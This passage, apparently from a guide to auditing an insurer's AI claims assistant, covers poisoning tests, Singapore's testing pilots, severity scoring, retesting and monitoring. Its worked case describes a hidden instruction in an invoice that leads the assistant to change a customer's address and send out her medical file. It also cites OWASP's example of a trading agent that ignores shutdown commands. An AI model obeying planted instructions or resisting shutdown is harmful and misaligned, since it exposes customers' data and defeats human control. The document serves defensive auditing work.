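The zeros in the last row are compatible with a true rate of up to 3%, so the auditor should also search the store, its index, the caches, the memory and the claim records directly. A search for "£17" would miss a note that says "flood excess is very low". If the application records which conversations had the clause in the context, the auditor can find such notes by listing everything the assistant saved from those conversations. The auditor should also repeat the questions the next day, in case an overnight job has copied the clause back into the store.

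The auditor can then repeat the test with the false figure in a repairer's invoice. This time the clause never enters the document store, so if £17 appears in a later conversation, it probably came through memory or the claim record.

### What the catalogues give a tester

ATLAS lists separate techniques for poisoning training data, document stores and agent memory, which make a convenient checklist for these tests. OWASP's AI Exchange also distinguishes poisoning a model during development from poisoning it while it is running.

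None of these headings is a test, and ISO/IEC 27090's advice on each threat is so short that it leaves little room for a test procedure. For the store and memory, the auditor can get a clear pass or fail by setting the missing details, such as how many questions to ask and how soon after removal the answers must be correct.

No catalogue can give the insurer such a test for pre-training data. An audit report that marks "data and model poisoning" as passed should therefore state which of the four places the auditor tested and for which the auditor relied on the provider's claims.

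## How organisations carry out these audits and act on the findings

The insurer's plan relies on the auditor being able to get a copy of the application, realistic test data and time with people who understand claims. Many testers in Singapore's pilot of outside testing had trouble getting at least one of these. In the pilot, covered in AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), 17 organisations, including banks, a hospital and an airport operator, worked with 16 testing firms.

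### The Singapore pilot

AI Verify Foundation's pilot covered 17 applications. Each had to be live or heading for release, and an outside firm had to test the whole product, not only its model. Twelve applications served the organisation's own staff, and in 12 a person checked the output. The pilot is evidence about how firms test, but it can't show how safe the applications were because the foundation didn't ask for the test results. It also can't show how common such testing is, because the organisations chose to take part.

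Each organisation also chose which risks mattered most. The Foundation's chart lists 15 applications under inaccurate output but only three each under security and inappropriate data disclosure. That emphasis makes some sense for tools that summarise documents for employees, but it would be a poor guide for the claims assistant, which reads strangers' emails and acts on them. Only three applications in the pilot used a model to direct an agent's work. When Singapore later held a trial of AI agents, indirect prompt injection emerged as the most prominent cybersecurity risk, according to *AI Agents Sandbox*, a summary by the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia.

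Many of the pilot's tests took the tester's and client's staff a combined 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks, or £6,000 to £12,000 at an assumed £120 an hour. Teams spent so long deciding what to test that most had time for only a few hundred test cases, though two ran tens or even hundreds of thousands.

Finding suitable test data was the most common difficulty, arising in 13 of the 17 cases. Five testers struggled with slow or limited access to the application, and five with confidentiality rules that prevented them from accessing data, system prompts or even the application. Four couldn't see enough of what happened between the input and the answer.

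One pitfall listed in AI Verify Foundation's *Vulcan x High Tech Manufacturing Firm* (2025) is failing to anticipate how high-volume tests would affect defences against floods of traffic. If the insurer's network blocked a scanner halfway through, the scanner might count the missing replies as failed attacks and produce a falsely clean report. The insurer can exempt the tester from traffic limits during the scan, as long as it leaves the guardrails on.

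A guest article in the main report, by Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI, says that catching a 0.01% failure with 99.99% confidence takes about 10,000 prompts. The actual number is about 92,000. With 10,000 independent prompts, the chance of seeing such a failure at least once is only

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The error matters because a buyer might accept 10,000 clean results as near-certainty. Mohiuddin is right that sending more and more prompts is a poor way to find rare failures, and the correct figure strengthens that conclusion.

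### Looking inside the application

The testers who learned most about an application's faults tended to have access to its intermediate steps. Changi General Hospital's application summarised medical reports and recommended when a patient should return for a check-up. The testing firm, Softserve, first compared the final output with a doctor's answer. It then checked whether the model had extracted the right facts from the reports, and used ordinary code to work out which recommendation the medical guideline gave for those facts. If the facts are right and the recommendation is wrong, the hospital knows which step to repair. Neither of these added checks needed a model to judge the results.

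AI Verify Foundation warns that a general quality score for a summary can hide the one error that matters. In a colonoscopy report, a wrong number of polyps could make the summary useless even if every other detail is correct. The equivalent for the insurer is a polite, accurate reply about a burst pipe that includes one line from another customer's medical report.

Testers in the pilot used judging models and human reviewers about equally often, one in 13 cases and the other in 14 (the report's text and table differ on which was which). Most testers who relied on a judging model had people check a sample of its verdicts.

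### A bank's chatbot in 2026

The pilot continued as the *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), which Singapore launched in July 2025. By May 2026 it had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). Changi General Hospital returned with a second application, a chatbot that answers junior doctors' questions about treatment and doses.

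The technology arm of Kasikornbank, a large Thai bank, also took part, with a chatbot that explains insurance cover to the bank's employees. GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) reports that the team expected a routine check because the chatbot does only one thing. The testing firm, Vulcan, went well beyond routine questions. The case study, *Jingjai*, lists data leakage and adversarial prompts among the risks, which Vulcan divided into 11 threats. Vulcan tested the chatbot in Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai written in Latin letters.

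Even a chatbot with a narrow purpose can receive messages written in many ways. The claims assistant may receive Polish without accents or a message that switches language halfway through, and a guardrail that works on standard Polish may not work on either. Another lesson from the sandbox, in AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Reflections, Insights and Readiness for 2026*, is that companies have to adapt guardrails to each application's context instead of copying them from another application.

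### Internal teams, outside testers and certification bodies

The insurer could use its own staff, hire a testing firm or seek certification.

| | Internal team | Outside testing firm | Certification body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Code, logs and colleagues, if managers agree | Whatever the client grants, sometimes only an API | Policies, records and interviews |
| Independence | Low if the team reports to the people who built the product | Higher, but the client pays and often sets the scope | Higher, but the company under assessment pays |
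| Main costs | Salaries and time taken from other work | Fees and the client's staff time | Fees and the work of preparing evidence |
| What the insurer gets | Findings, and tests it can repeat at any time | Findings from one period | A certificate for its management system |

Microsoft's internal red team published lessons from testing 100 generative AI products. The first is to understand what a system can do and where people use it, which is easier for insiders. Another is that an attacker doesn't need advanced mathematics to break an AI system, so an insurer without machine-learning researchers can still find serious faults, for example by giving a claims handler a few days to try to trick the assistant. Microsoft is describing work on its own products, so its account is better evidence of method than of how secure those products are.

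Outside testers bring experience of other companies' failures, but their independence has limits. In the pilot, the organisations decided which risks to prioritise, so even an honest tester could be given a scope that left out the most embarrassing risk. Some testers also sell fixes for the problems they find. Vulcan, for example, offers guardrails and monitoring, which gives it a commercial reason to find problems that a guardrail would solve. The insurer can reduce this conflict by asking for the raw results and getting any recommended product from another supplier.

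Secrecy also makes outside testing less useful. When Advai, another firm in the pilot, attacked a fact-checking service, it refined its attacks because it knew how each step of the system passed work to the next. A tester who sees only the chat window could need far more attempts to find the same faults, and the client would pay for the extra work.

For the claims assistant, the best arrangement is probably for an internal team to rerun the tests after each change and for an outside firm to test it before launch and after major changes. The outside firm should choose some of its own tests and report to someone who isn't responsible for the assistant's launch date.

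### What a certificate or a vendor's report tells a buyer

A smaller insurer that wants to buy the claims assistant might ask whether it is secure, and the seller might respond with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The certificate covers how the seller manages AI risks, so the buyer can expect records and a named person to ask, but not proof that anyone has tested whether a malicious invoice could be used to steal a claim file.

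The buyer should first check that the certificate covers the part of the company that makes the assistant. The buyer can then use the certificate to ask for evidence the management system should already have produced, such as the latest risk assessment for this product and the list of open findings. A seller with a working system could supply these documents quickly.

The same mistake occurs with SOC 2 reports, in which an auditor examines a supplier's security controls. TechnoLynx's *What an AI Security Assessment Tests on Your RAG, Chatbot, or Agent* (2026) points out that a model provider's SOC 2 report can't show whether the buyer's own application leaks data or makes unsafe tool calls. TechnoLynx benefits commercially from this argument, but it is correct, because the provider's auditors have never examined the insurer's lookup tool.

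A test report is better evidence, provided the tests were on the product and not the bare model. The buyer should check the product version, the dates, the routes the attacks took and the number of distinct attacks, and ask whether the seller fixed the problems found and who retested them. A claim such as "We blocked 99.2% of 10,000 attacks" means little if all 10,000 went through the chat window, or if the 80 that succeeded obtained customers' bank details.

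In May 2026 Singapore announced a scheme to accredit testers, to make them easier to judge. Under the scheme, described in AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, assessors check a firm's technical skill, finances and capacity, and accreditation lasts 12 months. The Foundation states that an accredited firm's assessment covers a defined scope at one time, excludes later changes, and leaves the buyer responsible for any remaining risk. A buyer could reasonably read any vendor's test report with those limits in mind.

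In April, Singapore proposed a common standard for testing generative AI systems, ISO/IEC 42119-8, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026). If ISO adopts it, buyers may find it easier to compare reports from different firms.

### Writing a finding that someone else can reproduce

After the tests, the auditor has to describe each failure in enough detail for a developer to reproduce it. Three of the pilot's testing teams had trouble reproducing their own results.

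Take the attack on the address-change tool from the insurer's audit plan. A repairer's invoice contains a hidden instruction, the customer asks the assistant about the invoice, and the assistant changes her address and sends her file to the new one. The record might look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Consequence | A stranger receives a customer's medical file |
| Input | The original PDF, including its hidden text |
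| Steps | Email the invoice as a repairer, then ask about it as the customer |
| Set-up | Dated model version, system prompt, guardrail version and threshold, contents of memory |
| Result | 9 successes in 30 attempts, each on a freshly restored copy |
| Evidence | Tool log, altered customer record, message in the test mailbox |
| Control that failed | Messages go only to the address on file, but the assistant can change that address |

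The first line gives the consequence because a manager who reads "prompt injection, 30% success rate" may not realise what the attacker gets. Counting successful prompts can also make a worse result look like an improvement. Suppose a scan of 1,000 attacks in November produces 40 successes, which all make the assistant write a rude poem. A scan of the same size in December produces two, but both send out a medical file. The success rate has fallen from 4% to 0.2%, but the danger to customers has grown.

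*Fourtitude.ai x AIDX* (AI Verify Foundation, 2025) describes a pilot in which the firm AIDX scored an insurer's customer-service chatbot by attack success rate. The rate is useful for comparing two versions under the same attacks, but the insurer needs a separate measure of severity to decide what to fix first.

### Rating severity with OWASP's system

Security teams commonly rate software flaws from 0 to 10 with CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. OWASP's extension for AI agents, AIVSS, starts with the CVSS score and raises it if the agent's abilities could make the flaw more damaging. OWASP released version 0.8 on 19 March (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*).

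The auditor could score the address attack in CVSS as follows. The attacker works over the internet and needs no account. The attack is complex because it has to get past a guardrail, and it requires a customer to ask about the invoice. The potential harm to confidentiality and to the accuracy of records is high, but the assistant stays available. The auditor treats the claims database as part of the assistant and so records no harm to other systems. OWASP gives the same combination a base score of 7.4 in one of its own examples.

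The auditor then scores ten characteristics of the agent at 0, 0.5 or 1:

| Characteristic | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Acts without human approval | 1 | It changes the address and sends the file by itself |
| Power of its tools | 0.5 | It can write to records, but only through a few tools |
| Natural language controls its actions | 1 | Text leads directly to tool calls |
| Uses its surroundings to decide | 0.5 | It sees emails and claim records, but little else |
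| Unpredictability | 0.5 | Its behaviour varies within limits set by guardrails |
| Opacity | 0.5 | Logs show its actions but not its reasons |
| Lasting memory | 1 | It keeps notes between conversations |
| Changes identity | 0 | It uses one fixed service account |
| Works with other agents | 0 | It works alone |
| Modifies itself | 0 | It can't change its instructions or tools |

These add up to 5. The threat multiplier depends on whether anyone has exploited the flaw. It is 1 for a flaw under active attack, 0.97 when a working demonstration exists, and 0.5 for a theoretical one. The tester has a working demonstration, so

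uplift = (10 − base score) × (sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

uplift = (10 − 7.4) × 0.5 × 0.97 ≈ 1.26

The last step multiplies the total by a mitigation factor: 1 for weak or absent defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong, validated ones. The insurer has a guardrail and a rule on recipients, but the attack got past both, so the factor is 1:

score = (7.4 + 1.26) × 1 ≈ 8.7

This falls in OWASP's "high" band, which runs from 7.0 to 8.9. Raising three numbers in the table by half a point each would make it 9.0, or "critical". OWASP advises against averaging scores or ranking findings by decimals within a band, which is sensible given how much judgement goes into each number.

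The mitigation factor deserves the most scrutiny. If the auditor had accepted the developers' view that their defences were strong, the score would have dropped to 5.8 ("medium"), below the CVSS score that OWASP describes as the floor. OWASP says the 0.67 is provisional, set by consensus among the designers and not yet calibrated. The auditor should give credit only for defences that stopped this particular attack in a test.

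AIVSS also has no term for how often the attack worked or how many customers it could affect. A flaw that exposes one file per doctored invoice could therefore fall in the same severity band as one that exposes every file at once. The insurer should list the attack's success rate and the number of customers it could affect beside the score.

In some cases, the uplift is the most informative part of the score. In one OWASP example, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of a long-running assistant. The base score is only 2.1, but the agent's characteristics raise the total to 7.1. In such cases, OWASP advises restricting the agent's freedom, memory or tools, because repairing the technical flaw alone would change little.

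### Fixing, retesting and accepting what remains

Each finding needs one owner with the authority to change the product. For the address attack, this might be the manager of the claims system, with a developer to write the fix. The owner shouldn't be listed as "the AI team", because then nobody in particular has to answer for a missed deadline. The insurer should also switch off the address tool until the fix is ready, since customers can change their address by phone.

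The stronger fix is the one in the audit plan, in which the client holds any change of address until the customer confirms it from the old address. The developer could also add a sentence to the system prompt telling the assistant to ignore instructions in invoices, which may lower the attack's success rate.

Someone other than the developer should then repeat the original attack. Since it first worked in 30% of attempts, a few failures prove little. The chance that an unfixed application would resist nine attempts in a row is

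0.7⁹ ≈ 4%

Nine failed attempts are therefore reasonable evidence of improvement, but the attack could still work one time in ten. Because the fix is ordinary code, the tester can check it more directly by calling the address tool by hand and confirming that the record stays the same until a reply arrives from the old address. The tester should also try new wordings of the hidden instruction and other ways to change the address, such as the website's account page.

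A retest must also include honest customers, because some will have lost access to their old email account and the new rule would lock them out. If 5 of 50 ordinary address changes fail for this reason, the insurer needs another route, such as a phone call with an identity check. That route also needs testing, because a fraudster could use it too.

Some risk will remain. A hidden instruction might still make the assistant request a change of address, and the customer would receive a puzzling message asking her to confirm it. The insurer may accept this risk, but a senior manager who would answer for the harm should make that decision, and the record should include the reason, the evidence and an expiry date. Without one, a decision made when the assistant handled 50 emails a day could still stand when it handles 5,000.

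### Changes that should trigger a new audit

OWASP recommends a new assessment after material changes to the system, after significant new attack methods appear, and at scheduled reviews. The insurer doesn't need to repeat everything each time:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version | All saved attacks, a sample of ordinary requests, and the checks on any judging model that uses it |
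| New system prompt | Tests of every rule the edit affects, plus the saved injection attacks |
| New source of documents, or new people who can write to the store | The data-flow diagram, access tests and the false-clause test |
| New tool or wider permissions | The diagram, direct calls to every tool, and all accepted risks |
| New kind of attack | That attack, by every route that could carry it |

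Staff may add policy documents every day, which makes a full audit of each one impractical. The approval step covers routine additions, and the organisation reopens the audit when the route for adding documents or the people involved change. The effects of small edits to the system prompt are easier to underestimate. A developer who adds "always resolve the customer's problem in one reply" to improve satisfaction scores might also make the assistant less likely to pass suspicious cases to a human.

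OWASP adds that combinations of agents, tools and policies can create risks that don't appear when someone assesses each part separately. The address tool, which defeated the rule on recipients, is an example. Accepted risks belong in the fourth row because a new tool can make a previously harmless weakness dangerous. Microsoft's red team similarly concluded from its own work that securing an AI system is never complete.

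### What to log and watch between audits

OWASP's description of tool misuse implies that each entry in the tool log should record at least the time of the call, the tool and agent involved, the parameters used, and the purpose. The insurer should also record the versions of the model, prompt and guardrail, or it may be unable to reproduce an incident a month later. Missing logs are themselves a finding. Although nothing is stolen in OWASP's example of an agent with gaps in its records, the example scores 8.3, close to the score for the address attack.

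Developers sometimes leave record-keeping too late. AI Verify Foundation notes that some applications don't keep detailed enough records of their live responses for later testing. An auditor can check the records by picking ten real replies from the previous month and asking the team to show which documents and tool results led to each.

Logs help only if somebody responds to them. For the claims assistant, a few signals would justify an alert:

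- the client blocks a message to an unknown address
- a guardrail fails to run
- requests to change an address rise sharply, especially after customers ask about invoices
- claims handlers start rejecting more of the assistant's drafts

The Foundation recommends monitoring when people ignore or overrule an application's output, which takes little extra work because handlers already make those decisions. A rise in rejected drafts from 3% to 9% might reveal a poisoned policy wording before a customer complains. A fall to zero could mean that handlers have stopped reading the drafts.

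The person who receives an alert at night also needs a way to stop the assistant. OWASP gives the example of a trading agent that ignores shutdown commands and keeps trading until staff disconnect it from the network. The insurer's emergency stop should therefore work outside the model, for example by revoking the passwords that the tools use. The audit plan's shutdown check should take place in the safe copy while the assistant is mid-task, to confirm that no message goes out afterwards.
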